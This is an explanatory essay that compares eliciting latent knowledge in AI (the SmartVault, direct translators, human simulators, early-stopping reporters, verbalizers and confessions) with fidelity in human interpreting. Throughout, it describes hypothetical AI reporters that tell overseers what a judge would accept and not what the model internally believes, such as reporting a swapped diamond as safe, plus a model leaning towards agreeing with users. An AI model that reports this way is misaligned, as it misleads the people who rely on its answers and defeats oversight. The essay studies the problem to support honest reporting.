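# Faithful translation and audience accommodation in AI systems that report their beliefs

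## AI reporters, interpreters and the listener who cannot check

An AI system can work out facts that its users have no way to see. Getting the system to report those facts is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave the problem its name and explained it with a story about a vault. People who depend on a human interpreter are in a similar position, because they hear a version of what someone said and cannot check it against the original. Scholars of interpreting have studied what goes wrong there for decades, and their work suggests questions to ask about AI.

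The SmartVault in the story is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and machinery that can act in combinations too complicated for its owner to follow, so the owner hands the controls to an AI. The AI's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure looks for a plan that will score well.

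Suppose the search lands on a plan in which someone swaps the diamond for a fake. The footage shows a diamond on its pedestal, and the owner, who sees only the footage, approves. The predictor represents the swap all the same. Christiano and colleagues argue that a model could not accurately predict the pictures from a tampered camera unless it in some sense "knew" about the tampering. (The inference is firmer for a tampered camera than for a perfect fake, which would look the same on film whether or not the predictor had kept track of it. For the fake, the story more or less has to stipulate the knowledge.)

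So the owner asks whether the diamond is still there. An honest "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if the owner never found out how the swap worked. Extra cameras might also reveal the swap, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, since a capable enough planner may get around them too.

### The machine-learning terms

The predictor can forecast text instead of video. A chatbot is built on a model that predicts the next piece of a text, and that model also counts as a predictor whenever somebody wants to know what it internally takes to be true. Between input and output, the model holds its working state as long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compares activations to neural activity in a brain because they carry what the model is processing and are very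 hard to decode.

A latent belief is something the predictor represents as true and uses in its predictions, whether or not it says so. Calling it a belief doesn't imply that the predictor is conscious. In the vault example, the latent belief is whatever pattern of activations represents "that diamond is a fake" and contributes to the forecast. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), the technical paper behind Anthropic's post, acknowledges that nobody can observe a latent belief directly. Every statement about one is therefore an inference from other evidence.

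The simplest tool for making that inference is a probe, a small classifier that takes in activations and picks one of a few preset labels, such as "diamond present" or "diamond absent". Researchers train the probe separately, without changing the predictor. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compare a probe with a model's own answers and caution that a probe may pick up information that the model does not base its response on. A successful probe therefore finds only a candidate for a latent belief, since the predictor may not use the information.

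A reporter is a model, or part of one, that engineers train to state the predictor's latent beliefs in human language, which can express more than a probe's labels. The listener is the person who receives the report and cannot inspect its source.

Two standard methods for training chatbots matter here. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers take a trained model and train it further on examples that include the desired answer, such as a question about the vault paired with an answer a human wrote. The model changes until its outputs are close to those answers.

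In reinforcement learning, the model learns from rewards rather than from answers it can copy. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the model sees a prompt, produces a response and gets a reward, and over time learns to produce the kinds of answers that score well. The reward usually combines several things, including correctness, helpfulness and user preferences. When it comes from human ratings, people grade or compare responses, and a second model commonly learns to predict their ratings so that nobody has to read every response. Raters can reward an answer for being true only to the extent that they can tell it is true.

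### Kinds of reporter

Christiano and colleagues picture the reporter as a second "head", or output stage, on the predictor. The existing head turns the predictor's understanding of the scene into video. The new one would turn the same understanding into answers to questions, so the reporter would not have to work out separately what is happening in the vault. It would be trained on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is obvious, and human labellers can be sure of the right answer. The researchers hope that honest answering will carry over to cases where the labellers cannot be sure.

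A verbalizer is a language model that turns the activations of another model, often a copy of itself, into text. Unlike a probe, which chooses among labels, a verbalizer writes sentences, so it can in principle mention things nobody thought to list. According to *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which proposes a way to read activations across different models, most trained verbalizers explain only their own model's activations.

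Researchers build verbalizers in several ways. The simplest is to insert an activation into an unmodified language model and prompt the model to describe the activation. Other researchers fine-tune the verbalizer on questions about activations, whose answers they already know from the text the predictor was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tune the verbalizer on text summaries, then use reinforcement learning to reward it according to how well a second model can rebuild the activation from its description.

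Verbalizers can confabulate, producing content that the source does not support. Anthropic reports that its verbalizer sometimes invents details of the text the predictor was reading. A person can catch those by checking the text, but invented details about the predictor's reasoning are much harder to catch.

Someone can also ask the model about itself. OpenAI's "confession" is one such reporter. After its main answer, the model writes a second output on how well it followed its instructions, and a separate reward depends only on that output's honesty. The confession is about the model's own conduct, while the vault's owner wants to know about a diamond, but both listeners depend on the model's account in much the same way.

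A model could describe its internal state correctly without drawing on that state, by guessing well from what it has read about models like itself. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as introspective only if, among other things, it describes the state correctly and depends on it causally, so that changing the state would change the report. Results are mixed on whether models have any access to their own states that an outside observer lacks, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

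### Interpreters at work

Interpreting is the human version of the job. Pöchhacker (2023), in *Re-interpreting interpreting*, describes the established conception of it: a bilingual person lets the users of two languages communicate by giving a faithful rendering on the spot. (What "faithful" requires is a long argument of its own.)

In interpreting, as the translation scholar Otto Kade defined it in 1968, the interpreter receives the source once and renders it in real time, with no chance to revise. Pöchhacker follows this definition. People often distinguish interpreting from translation as speech versus writing, but Kade's definition also covers sign language interpreting and reading a letter aloud in another language as one goes. A translator can return to a difficult sentence the next morning, and a reader who doubts the translation can take both texts to someone else. A listener who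 doubts an interpreter can do this only if someone recorded the speech.

Interpreters work in two main modes. In consecutive interpreting, the speaker stops after a sentence or a much longer stretch, and the interpreter then renders it, usually from notes. Moody (2011) recounts in *What is a Faithful Interpretation?* that speeches at the League of Nations could run for an hour or longer before the interpreter took the podium and delivered the whole speech again. In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking, typically from a soundproof booth. Headsets and microphones made this mode practical, and it was shown to work at the Nuremberg trials. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025), a review of interpreting research for builders of speech translation systems, cites average delays of two to five seconds. Whispered interpreting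 is simultaneous interpreting without the booth, spoken straight into the listener's ear.

Large international conferences mostly use the simultaneous mode. Courts use both modes, under strict rules. The Alaska Court System rules out "summary" interpreting, and Fairfax County's code forbids court interpreters to alter, omit, add or even explain anything, because the English proceedings must reflect precisely what the person said.

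Interpreting at medical appointments is usually consecutive, and the interpreter is often not a professional. Moody attributes most of the world's interpreting to community interpreters, who often have little or no special training and typically help friends, relatives or other members of their own language community. For interpreters who do work to a standard, *Prompts and Examples*, draft guidance from the US National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), allows them to step out of the role to ask what a term means or point out a misunderstanding, provided that everyone can tell when the interpreter is speaking for themselves.

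### The shared structure, and where it gives way

A doctor who speaks no Somali cannot understand a Somali-speaking patient, and the owner of the vault cannot read the AI's activations. Each depends on an intermediary with access to the source, and each also judges how well the intermediary did. The doctor accepts the interpreter's translation and carries on, and the owner, acting as rater, gives the AI's answer a high score.

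An obstetrics resident in *Providers' Perceptions of Challenges in Obstetrical Care for Somali Women* recalled talking at length and then hearing the interpreter say very little. "I have no idea if that's right, I guess that is," she said. A doctor in *Exploring the limitations of language interpretation*, a study of clinicians at the French immigration office, was able to catch an inaccurate translation. He asked a son to find out whether his mother had a cold, a sore throat and a cough, or an ear, nose and throat infection, and the son asked her whether she was sick. The doctor happened to understand the son's question, so he objected at once.

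The comparison between interpreters and AI is an argument by analogy, and parts of it are weak. Research on interpreting and research on AI have had little contact. Even machine translation research, which is much closer to interpreting, has developed largely apart from interpreting research, as Sperber and colleagues note. A finding about interpreters can suggest what to look for in a model, but it cannot show that the model does it. A patient also means to tell the doctor something and may protest if the doctor seems to have misunderstood, whereas activations are not a message to anyone and the predictor gives no sign when a report is wrong.

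Probably the largest difference between interpreters and AI reporters is that bilingual people can check an interpreter's work, but nobody can read a model's activations fluently. For *I Know Hyena. Do you Know Hyena?*, Torkpoor, Fioretos and colleagues (2022) recorded dementia assessments in Sweden and had bilingual people transcribe and translate them, so they could tell that interpreters had sometimes added their own corrections.

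### What a report can follow

An interpreter is supposed to follow the source, which includes passing on a patient's insult to a doctor. Under NCIHC's *National Standards of Practice*, interpreters should repeat even what seems irrelevant or rude. Sperber and colleagues extend the principle to flawed arguments and lies, as long as the speaker meant them.

An interpreter can follow the listener's expectations instead of the speaker's words. Elderkin-Thompson, Silver and Waitzkin (2001), in *When nurses double as interpreters*, studied visits to a Californian clinic where bilingual nurses without interpreter training relayed what Spanish-speaking patients told their physicians. Some of what the nurses passed on matched what a clinician would expect rather than what the patient had said, so a physician would have little reason to question it.

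The remaining possibility is own-knowledge substitution, in which the interpreter or reporter answers from their own knowledge instead of from the source. In one visit described in *Interpreter-mediated diabetes consultations*, a doctor explained at length how kidneys work and then asked whether that was reasonably well understood. The interpreter answered "Mm" and never put the question to the patient. The interpreter may have judged the patient's understanding correctly, but the doctor mistook the interpreter's answer for the patient's.

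Adding one's own knowledge to a report is a fault even when that knowledge is accurate. An earlier NCIHC draft, *Confidentiality*, describes a specialist who tells a patient to come back in six months. The interpreter happens to know that the patient is pregnant, which nobody has mentioned. That fact may matter a great deal to her care, but she didn't say it, and an interpreter who added it to her answer would be misreporting her. Similarly, a reporter that has more accurate information than the predictor should still report what the predictor believes, including its mistakes.

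Suppose the diamond in the vault has been replaced with a fake. A reporter that reports what the predictor represents, which Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, tells the owner that the diamond is gone. Their human simulator says the diamond is there, because a person watching the footage would say so. A verbalizer might give the same wrong answer without using the activations, simply because diamonds in guarded vaults tend to stay there. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes how hard it is to separate what an activation encoded from what the verbalizer already knew. When the real diamond is in place, all three reporters say it is there, so a rater has no reason to mark any of them down.

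## Direct translation and human simulation

A direct translator and a human simulator agree whenever the real diamond is on its pedestal. To say exactly when they disagree, we need an account of what a belief looks like in both the predictor and the person asking the question. Christiano and colleagues use a deliberately simple account, in which the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net.

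### The two Bayes nets

A Bayes net is a diagram of things that may or may not be so, with probabilities attached. Each thing is a node, and arrows run from a node to whatever depends on it. A small net for the vault might have four nodes: the plan that the machinery carries out, whether there is a swap, whether the real diamond is in the room, and what the camera shows. The plan affects the chance of a swap, a swap removes the diamond, and the footage depends on both, because a fake can stand in for the real thing. For every node, the net gives the probability of each possible value given the values of the nodes that feed into it. Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete history of the vault (the vertical bar means "given"):

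P(plan, swap, diamond, footage) = P(plan) × P(swap | plan) × P(diamond | swap) × P(footage | swap, diamond)

Such a net is easy to run forwards, by picking a value for the plan, then for the swap, and so on down to the footage. Working backwards from the footage to its causes, which is called inference, is harder. It requires comparing all the histories that could have produced the footage, and any sizeable net has far too many to list, so real systems can usually only approximate inference.

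The predictor's net has far more than four nodes, and they might include the voltage on a particular wire as well as the location of the diamond. The predictor fixes the nodes for the footage so far and for the plan, computes the probabilities of everything else, and forecasts the remaining footage. If it forecasts a diamond on screen because a robber will tamper with the camera, those probabilities must reflect the tampering.

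The human who labels the training data also has a net, but with different nodes. The human sees the early footage, the plan and the later footage, infers what probably happened, and answers the question using the relevant nodes.

Christiano and colleagues don't think that real models or people work this way. A trained model is likely to be messier, with shortcuts and different methods for different situations. They use the picture anyway because they want a training method that works however the predictor reasons, so failing on a tidy Bayes net is enough to rule a method out. They also doubt that a messier predictor would make an honest reporter any easier to train.

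### The two reporters

The direct translator computes each node of the human's net as a function of nodes in the predictor's. Suppose the human has a single node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor represents what is at every point in space. The translator finds the point that holds the diamond and checks which of the human's values covers it. Probabilities carry over too, so if the predictor assigns a total probability of 0.9 to histories with the diamond in a robber's pack, that value gets 0.9 in the human's net. The translator then answers the question from the same human nodes a person would have used.

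All this assumes that a suitable function exists. Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no general way to specify one, or even to show that one must exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because both correspond to the same reality, so it should be possible to go from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human's net.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when a translation of this kind is guaranteed. They take two models that make the same predictions about two sets of observations, where each model has a hidden variable that accounts for whatever the two sets have in common. One model's hidden variable is certain to be a function of the other's only if each set of observations is enough on its own to reveal it. The temperature of a gas qualifies, since two distant samples of the gas each give it away. Whether a diamond is genuine does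 not qualify if the only observations are film of a perfect fake. A translation may still exist in that case, but the theorem doesn't promise one. (Concepts that fail to line up are also a problem for any account of faithfulness.)

The human simulator takes much less from the predictor. It uses only the early footage, the plan and the forecast of the later footage, not the computation that produced the forecast. It then runs inference in the human's net and reads off the answer, as the human labeller did.

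Christiano had written both reporters as formulas in an earlier post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Slightly simplified, they are:

Direct translation: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

Human simulation: Answer(q, P(s | ω))

Here q is the question and ω is the footage. A history of the vault is s in the human's terms and s′ in the AI's. The human assigns probabilities P, and the AI assigns P′. The function c converts the AI's histories into the human's terms, and "Answer" puts the result into words. In direct translation, the inference happens in the AI's model, and c then converts the result. Human simulation involves no conversion, because the AI's model supplies only the footage and the human's model infers the history from it.

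The post compares a cat in a room with a hacked camera that shows a cat in an empty room. The human's model includes both possibilities, since people know that cameras can be hacked. The function c maps the AI's real cat to the human's real cat, and the AI's hacked camera to the human's hacked camera. A human simulator, which works from the footage, reports a real cat in both cases, because a cat on film usually means there is a cat. So human simulation can give a wrong answer even when the human has every concept needed for the right one.

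Christiano and colleagues say that the direct translator fills in the human's net with what the human *should* believe, and the human simulator with what the human *would* believe after seeing the video and the plan. "Should" is a little misleading, because it means what the human should believe if the predictor is right, and the predictor may be wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats honesty, which is accurate reporting of one's own beliefs, as a separate property from truthfulness. In one of its examples, a weather-reporting AI relies on a wind gauge that has jammed at "no wind". If the AI doesn't know about the jam, it can honestly report a calm day during a gale.

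"Would" also needs explaining, because the human may already have the data. Friedl and colleagues also describe a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner readings to a person. The person receives everything the AI receives but can't interpret the scanner's point clouds, so the AI may have a much better idea of the shapes and distances of nearby objects. Likewise, the vault's owner can read every motor command in the plan but can't tell what the commands would do together.

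### The example in numbers

The probabilities in this vault example are invented, since Christiano and colleagues give none. The machinery is about to carry out a long plan overnight. The predictor works out what the commands will do and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the diamond being swapped for a fake. The fake is good enough that the camera will show what looks like a diamond either way. The owner can't follow the commands and assigns a swap a probability of 0.01 because swaps are rare.

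The forecast footage doesn't change the owner's mind. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a swap after seeing a diamond on film is

(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.01

where each 1 is the chance that the camera shows a diamond, with a swap and without. The footage was certain in both cases, so it is no evidence for either. The direct translator therefore reports a probability of 0.10 that the diamond is there, and the human simulator reports 0.99. Neither of them has made a mistake in its calculation.

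Now suppose a plan lets a thief carry off the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor gives the theft a probability of 0.99, leaving the rest for a fault in the film, and the direct translator reports a probability of 0.01 that the diamond is there. The owner again starts with a 0.01 probability of theft, or odds of 1 to 99. But film of a thief leaving with the diamond is, say, 10,000 times as likely if there was a theft as if there wasn't. The odds become 10,000 to 99, or about 101 to 1, and the probability that the diamond is still there falls to 0.01. The human simulator also reports 0.01. A labeller who watched the film would mark both reports correct.

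A tiny change in a robbery can distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of a 2022 contest for ideas about the problem, describes a hypothetical robber who puts a screen in front of the camera, playing a film of the vault with the diamond in place. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each new attempt. By the tenth, it goes up between two frames, so the camera records nothing odd. The direct translator gives much the same report for the ninth and tenth attempts, since the diamond is gone in both. The human simulator reports the diamond missing in the first nine attempts but safe in the tenth.

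### What counts as a clear failure

Many bad answers involve no dishonesty, because the predictor may be wrong or the question may have no definite answer. Christiano and colleagues look for cases in which the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong.

They think the model understands a question well enough if it can predict what people would say in reply to almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. A model that can predict how people talk about diamonds, and about things being "still in the room", has the information it needs to interpret "Is the diamond still in the room?" correctly.

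An answer can usually be unambiguously wrong only if it concerns something concrete that people can easily understand, in a situation that is a central example of its kind. If someone quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and takes the real one, they have clearly robbed the vault. It is harder to classify what someone has done if they replace the diamond's atoms one at a time with other carbon atoms over many years, so a reporter that misses this hasn't clearly failed. A small difference in probability doesn't make an answer unambiguously wrong either. If the predictor had given the swap a probability of 0.02 and the owner had given it 0.01, the difference between reporting a 0.98 and a 0.99 probability that no swap happened wouldn't be a concern.

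Knowledge is the hardest of the three to establish. According to Christiano and colleagues, the best sign that a model knows an event happened is that it correctly predicts the event's observable effects while answering that the event didn't happen. An appendix to their report adds more technical signs. Some part of the model's computation should correlate reliably with the event, and this correlation should improve the model's predictions. In the case at hand, those predictions should also fit the actual world much better than a world in which the model's answer was true.

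Suppose the robber's film of the vault is a loop that flickers every twenty seconds. A predictor that forecasts the flicker is almost certainly tracking the loop, and its forecast would be poor if the camera were working normally. If the reporter answers that the camera is fine, it has clearly failed. Failure is less clear with the perfect fake, which leaves no such sign in the forecast.

*Is ELK enough?*, a post, bases an objection on this weakness. It considers plans that tamper with the sensors early on and never undo the tampering. Some of these plans end with the diamond stolen and others don't. The post argues that a competent predictor might stop tracking the real diamond once the sensors show only fake footage, since tracking it would do little to help predict that footage. A direct translator working from such a predictor would answer "yes" for every plan, including the thefts, where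 one would expect it to answer "no". By the three criteria this wouldn't be a failure of the reporter, because it would have faithfully passed on everything the predictor represented, but an owner relying on its answer could still lose the diamond.

It is hard to tell what ordinary models know, too. In an experiment on training methods, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) showed a small language model one-digit additions with a user's answer and asked whether the answer was right. Before any training on the task, the model was correct only 52.6% of the time and leaned heavily towards agreeing with the user. The question is easy to understand and the correct sums are beyond dispute, but the errors alone don't establish that the model knew better. For that, one would want to see the same model get the same sums right when no user had suggested an answer.

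Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition of knowledge and don't expect one until somebody solves the problem. Until then, they rely on human judgment to decide whether a model really knew something. They acknowledge that this sounds unsatisfactory, but the cases they use against existing training methods are meant to be so clear that the definition hardly matters.

### Reporters that are neither one nor the other

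So far the human simulator has been a copy of an ordinary person watching a screen. Christiano and colleagues look for a way to detect this kind of simulator, which leads them to a more careful one that is harder to tell from a direct translator. They imagine a trusted person who operates the vault by hand, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the footage truthfully. If the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find by looking, the operator might think of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and use flaw 9. A watcher might think of flaws 12, 17 and 90, find no sign of them, and conclude that nothing happened. A reporter that copies the watcher would then answer wrongly and score worse.

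A best-inference reporter would get it right. It still takes only the footage and the plan and uses only human concepts, but it reasons with them as well as it can. In effect, it checks all hundred flaws and finds that the plan exploits number 9. It can't be perfect, because some inferences are beyond any computer. If the operator encrypts a message, for example, the reporter won't be able to recover the text. But if the predictor correctly predicted that the trick would leave no trace on film, it must have inferred which flaw the operator was using, and a reporter with similar reasoning ability should be able to do the same. When the predictor misses the trick, the direct translator also gets the answer wrong. So the operator's labels favour neither the best-inference reporter nor the direct translator.

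They come apart when a plan depends on something that no person knows. Christiano and colleagues suggest a quirk of transistors that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look innocent to people. The predictor has learned about the quirk, so the direct translator reports the tampering. The best-inference reporter has no concept that would let it see anything wrong with the plan. If the predictor's estimate of a swap is 0.9 for both kinds of hidden swap, the reported probabilities that the diamond is there look roughly like this:

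| What happens | Direct translator | Simulator of an ordinary watcher | Best-inference reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Theft in plain view | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Swap using a flaw that people could find | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Swap using physics that people don't know | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Teaching people more physics would move the last row but not eliminate it. The Alignment Research Center explains that by "human simulator" it means a model of where the process would end if AI helped humans train another AI, which helped humans train another, and so on. It allows that a simulator of such well-informed people might answer every question correctly, in which case the difference between simulation and translation would no longer matter to the owner. But nobody has shown that the process gets that far, and a simulator of any earlier stage would miss whatever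 people at that stage would miss.

The early-stopping reporter misleads even though it uses the predictor's hidden beliefs. It comes out of an attempt to favour honesty by rewarding speed. The predictor works out events roughly in order and reaches the final footage last. Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips long after the thief has gone. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but a human simulator has to wait for the end of the footage to learn whether a person would notice the rip. Penalising slow answers should therefore favour the translator.

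But the owner's reaction is sometimes settled before the facts are. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. When the robber tampers with the camera, it is already clear that the owner will be satisfied, even though the theft may still not happen.

Suppose the predictor at that moment assigns a probability of 0.6 to a theft and 0.999 to the owner being satisfied, and that a reporter may answer once it is 95% sure. A direct translator has to keep reading, because it isn't yet 95% sure whether the diamond will be in the room. The early-stopping reporter answers "yes" if it is sure either that the diamond will be in the room or that the owner will think so. It is already sure the owner will think so, so it stops reading and reports that the diamond is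 safe. If it had kept reading, it would have found that the predictor ends up predicting a theft.

Without such a shortcut, this reporter keeps reading the predictor's beliefs and translates them honestly. If a robber tampers with the camera clumsily, the owner's reaction is uncertain, so the reporter reads on until it reaches the theft and reports it. Someone who tested the reporter on a series of clumsy robberies would find it accurate every time, and would correctly find that its answers depended on the predictor's internal state.

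The Alignment Research Center describes another kind of mixed reporter, which might arise when a predictor has two quite different ways of representing the world. The reporter could translate from one of them and use human simulation whenever the predictor is using the other. The owner would then get both honest and dishonest answers from the same reporter, depending on which representation the predictor was using and not on the question.

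In another of the Center's examples, the reporter uses the predictor's state only as a source of random numbers. It works out which histories a person would consider possible after seeing the footage, then uses the random numbers to pick one. If two vaults had identical footage but only one had been robbed, the reporter might well give different answers because the random numbers differed. It could easily report the safe diamond as the stolen one.

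### The dispute over the name

A "human simulator" need not represent a human, although the name suggests a model that represents some person and predicts what that person would say. The formula for human simulation consists of probabilities for various histories of the vault and a way of putting the result into words. A reporter could give exactly the answers this formula gives by inferring from the footage what probably happened.

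Some people who work on the problem find the name misleading for this reason. They think it makes the reporter sound eager to please, when the real fault is that it does its own reasoning instead of reading what the predictor has worked out. Many reporters could have that fault, including some that use concepts unlike any human's. They would all get stuck on hard questions, even if they were trying to tell the truth, because training on questions that people can answer doesn't push a reporter to become better than people at answering them.

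The idea of a reporter that tries to please appeared earlier, in Christiano's *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, the post just before the one with the formulas. There he worried about a model that predicts how a human would answer. He then broadened the concern to any model that answers well only to score well in training, and called this the "instrumental policy", as opposed to the "intended policy" of answering honestly. The later post treats reasoning with the human's picture of the world as a separate danger. Such reasoning could be the simplest way to produce the right answers, even for an AI with no other reason to model people.

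If a labeller regularly mistakes a glint on the glass for the diamond, a reporter that predicts the labeller will repeat the error, while one that reasons from the footage will tend not to. Both will miss the perfect fake. Methods for detecting the first kind of reporter may not work on the second. Several entries to the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed looking inside the reporter for signs that it could predict human behaviour, but this might find nothing in a reporter that has no model of human behaviour.

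More recent papers mostly define the reporter by its answers. For Harris and colleagues, a human simulator reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence, however it arrives at that answer. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that simulates "the evaluation mechanism", which need not be a person, since another AI now often does the grading. Under either description, a reporter that reasons for itself still counts as a simulator if it gives the answer the judge would. If its answer matches neither the judge's belief nor the predictor's, it is a case of own-knowledge substitution. The interpreter who answered "Mm" for the diabetes patient may also have been substituting their own knowledge, without considering what the doctor hoped to hear.

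## What makes a rendering faithful

The interpreter who answered "Mm" for the diabetes patient plainly failed to pass on a question. Most cases are less plain, because scholars of translation and interpreting disagree about what a rendering has to keep. Suppose a finance director tells foreign investors, through an interpreter, "Well, the auditors think we probably lost four million." How freely may the interpreter put that? (Imagine each rendering in the investors' language, though it appears in English.)

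### Standards for interpreters

The most direct test compares the words of the rendering with those of the original. *Simultaneous interpretation* (Barik, 2002) lists three ways an interpreter can depart from the original: omitting, adding or substituting material. A substitution may count as an error if it differs considerably from the original. "We lost four million" omits "well", "the auditors think" and "probably". "The auditors believe we probably lost four million euros" omits "well", substitutes "believe" for "think" and adds a currency.

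According to *Omission in simultaneous interpreting as a deliberate act* (Korpal, 2012), Barik accepted leaving out articles, connectives, fillers, and hedges such as "well" and "you see". But "probably" is also a hedge, in the ordinary sense of the word, and if the interpreter drops it, the director sounds certain.

Words also rarely match one for one across languages, as Moody points out, and interpreters leave things out on purpose. Korpal had six professionals and eleven trainees interpret English speeches into Polish. Each speech contained 19 passages that an interpreter might sensibly drop, such as exact repetitions and "How shall I put it…". Even at the slower speed, the professionals dropped an average of 7 and the trainees about 8. Not all of these omissions were deliberate, since both groups' explanations averaged about midway between free choice and mental overload. Still, treating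 them all as errors would penalize interpreters for being easier to follow. A defender of counting could reply that a tally only shows where two versions differ, and a judge can then decide which differences matter.

Other researchers score propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. The director's sentence contains roughly three: the company lost four million, this is probable, and the auditors think so. "We lost four million" keeps only the first. Moody describes a 1983 scheme in which judges gave points for each unit of information that the rendering kept, and accuracy averaged between 70% and 90%.

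If every unit earns the same points, an interpreter who drops a repetition loses as much as one who drops a figure. Gieshoff and Albl-Mikasa (2022), in *Interpreting accuracy revisited*, discuss this problem and suggest sorting the units by importance. *Quality in simultaneous interpreting with text*, a study of United Nations interpreting, similarly grades mistakes as minor, major or critical.

Somebody still has to choose the weights. Suppose a rendering earns three points for stating the loss of four million, one for saying it is only probable, and one for attributing the view to the auditors. "We lost four million" then scores 60%, while "The auditors think we probably lost money" scores 40%. An investor might prefer the second version, which is vague but doesn't present an opinion as fact. It is best to fix the weights in advance, according to what the listener will use the information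 for.

Danica Seleskovitch, who founded an influential school of interpreting in Paris, wanted interpreters to grasp the meaning, discard the wording and express the meaning afresh. "In the auditors' view, a loss of four million is likely" shares little wording with the original but easily meets this standard. If everyone has been talking in euros all morning, "four million euros" meets it too, since the currency was already part of what the director meant.

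But nobody can inspect a meaning without words. An interpreter who misunderstood the director could faithfully express the misunderstanding. Moody also mentions deaf people, fluent in the written language, who prefer a sign for each word because they want the exact terms or don't trust the interpreter's signing. One reply is a test that Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, takes from the interpreter Roderick Jones: the rendering should be what the speaker would have said if fluent in the other language. Other bilingual people can apply this test without a theory of wordless meaning.

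The German scholar Hans Vermeer put the purpose of a translation first, calling it the skopos, from the Greek. Moody places him among writers who wanted the message to serve the same purpose for its new audience as the original did. Fantinuoli gives an example of a translation system that fails to do this in a business meeting. It gets the names and figures right but runs two turns behind and loses the cues that show whether a decision is tentative or final, so the participants give up and switch to English.

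Moody wants interpreters to be faithful to the content of what people say as well as to the intent behind it. If they didn't have to be faithful to content, a purpose could excuse almost any change. For example, if the director is preparing investors for a smaller dividend, an interpreter could replace her sentence with "Expect a smaller dividend", which might prepare them better but isn't what she said.

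The interpreting scholar Brian Harris compared the interpreter to an honest spokesperson, who re-expresses a speaker's ideas and manner "as accurately as possible and without significant omissions". An honest spokesperson for the director would keep her mention of the auditors and her "probably", and perhaps her weary tone. But the word "significant" leaves open the hard decisions about what can be left out. Ordinary spokespeople are also expected to make their own side look good, which Harris's "honest" is meant to exclude. Moody sees the comparison's looseness as an advantage, because a spokesperson can make some mistakes and still be trustworthy.

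The Israeli translation scholar Gideon Toury distinguished adequacy, which means following the norms of the source text, from acceptability, following those of the receiving culture. Indian investors would probably find "forty lakh" more natural than "four million", and the figure is the same because a lakh is 100,000. In a culture where blunt bad news is rude, "There may have been a small setback" might be even more acceptable, but it omits the figure. A critic could object that the distinction doesn't tell translators which to favor, but Toury mainly wanted to describe what translators do, and he expected most of them to compromise.

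### Errors, vagueness, hedges and puns

Suppose the director says "four million" while the slide behind her shows forty million. Sperber and colleagues summarise Jones's advice that the interpreter should silently correct an obvious slip or express doubt without embarrassing the speaker, because listeners who hear the slip repeated may blame the interpreter and lose trust. Fantinuoli also treats silent correction as part of faithful interpreting. Sperber and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how eager interpreters should be to make such corrections, and wonder whether users would want a machine to make them at all, or only if they were visible on a screen.

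An interpreter who silently corrects the figure has to be right both that the loss was forty million and that the director meant to say so. The slide may be out of date, or the director may have misread the accounts and sincerely believe the loss was four million, in which case "forty" attributes to her something she doesn't believe. The investors couldn't detect either mistake. Saying "Four million, though the slide shows forty" avoids both mistakes, provided that the investors can tell the interpreter added the comment. In consecutive mode, the interpreter can ask the director which figure she meant.

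Now suppose she says only that the company "lost quite a lot", and the interpreter has seen the figure of four million in the briefing papers. Adding the figure would be own-knowledge substitution. She may be vague because she isn't sure, or because she doesn't want the investors to know. Sometimes the other language requires a more specific word than the one she used. Indonesian has one word for a "we" that includes the person addressed and another for a "we" that doesn't, so if she says "we lost quite a lot", the interpreter has to decide whether the investors share the loss. Again, it's best to ask her. If the interpreter can't ask and the difference matters, they should say that the original was ambiguous.

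Hedges can be just as hard to translate. A Turkish director could say "zarar etmişiz", where part of the verb's ending shows that she heard about the loss or inferred it. English verbs have no such ending, but "Apparently, we made a loss" conveys much the same thing. Leaving out the hedge would make her sound as if she knew about the loss firsthand. Translating "probably" as "with 70% probability" would be the opposite mistake, because it adds a number she didn't give.

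If the director jokes that the balance sheet has lost its balance, the pun probably won't survive translation. Someone following Vermeer could substitute another joke that gets a laugh, while Harris's spokesperson would try to stay closer to the director's. Sperber and colleagues also mention telling listeners that the speaker was joking. Any of these will do if the investors don't mistake the joke for news about the accounts.

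### Claim, confidence and attribution

Listeners can recover from some bad renderings. Moody reports that Dennis Cokely, who studied sign language interpreting, distinguished errors that an audience can mentally repair from errors that it doesn't notice and mistakes for the speaker's message. Listeners can usually repair clumsy word order, but not "We lost four million", which is fluent and plausible and gives the investors no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

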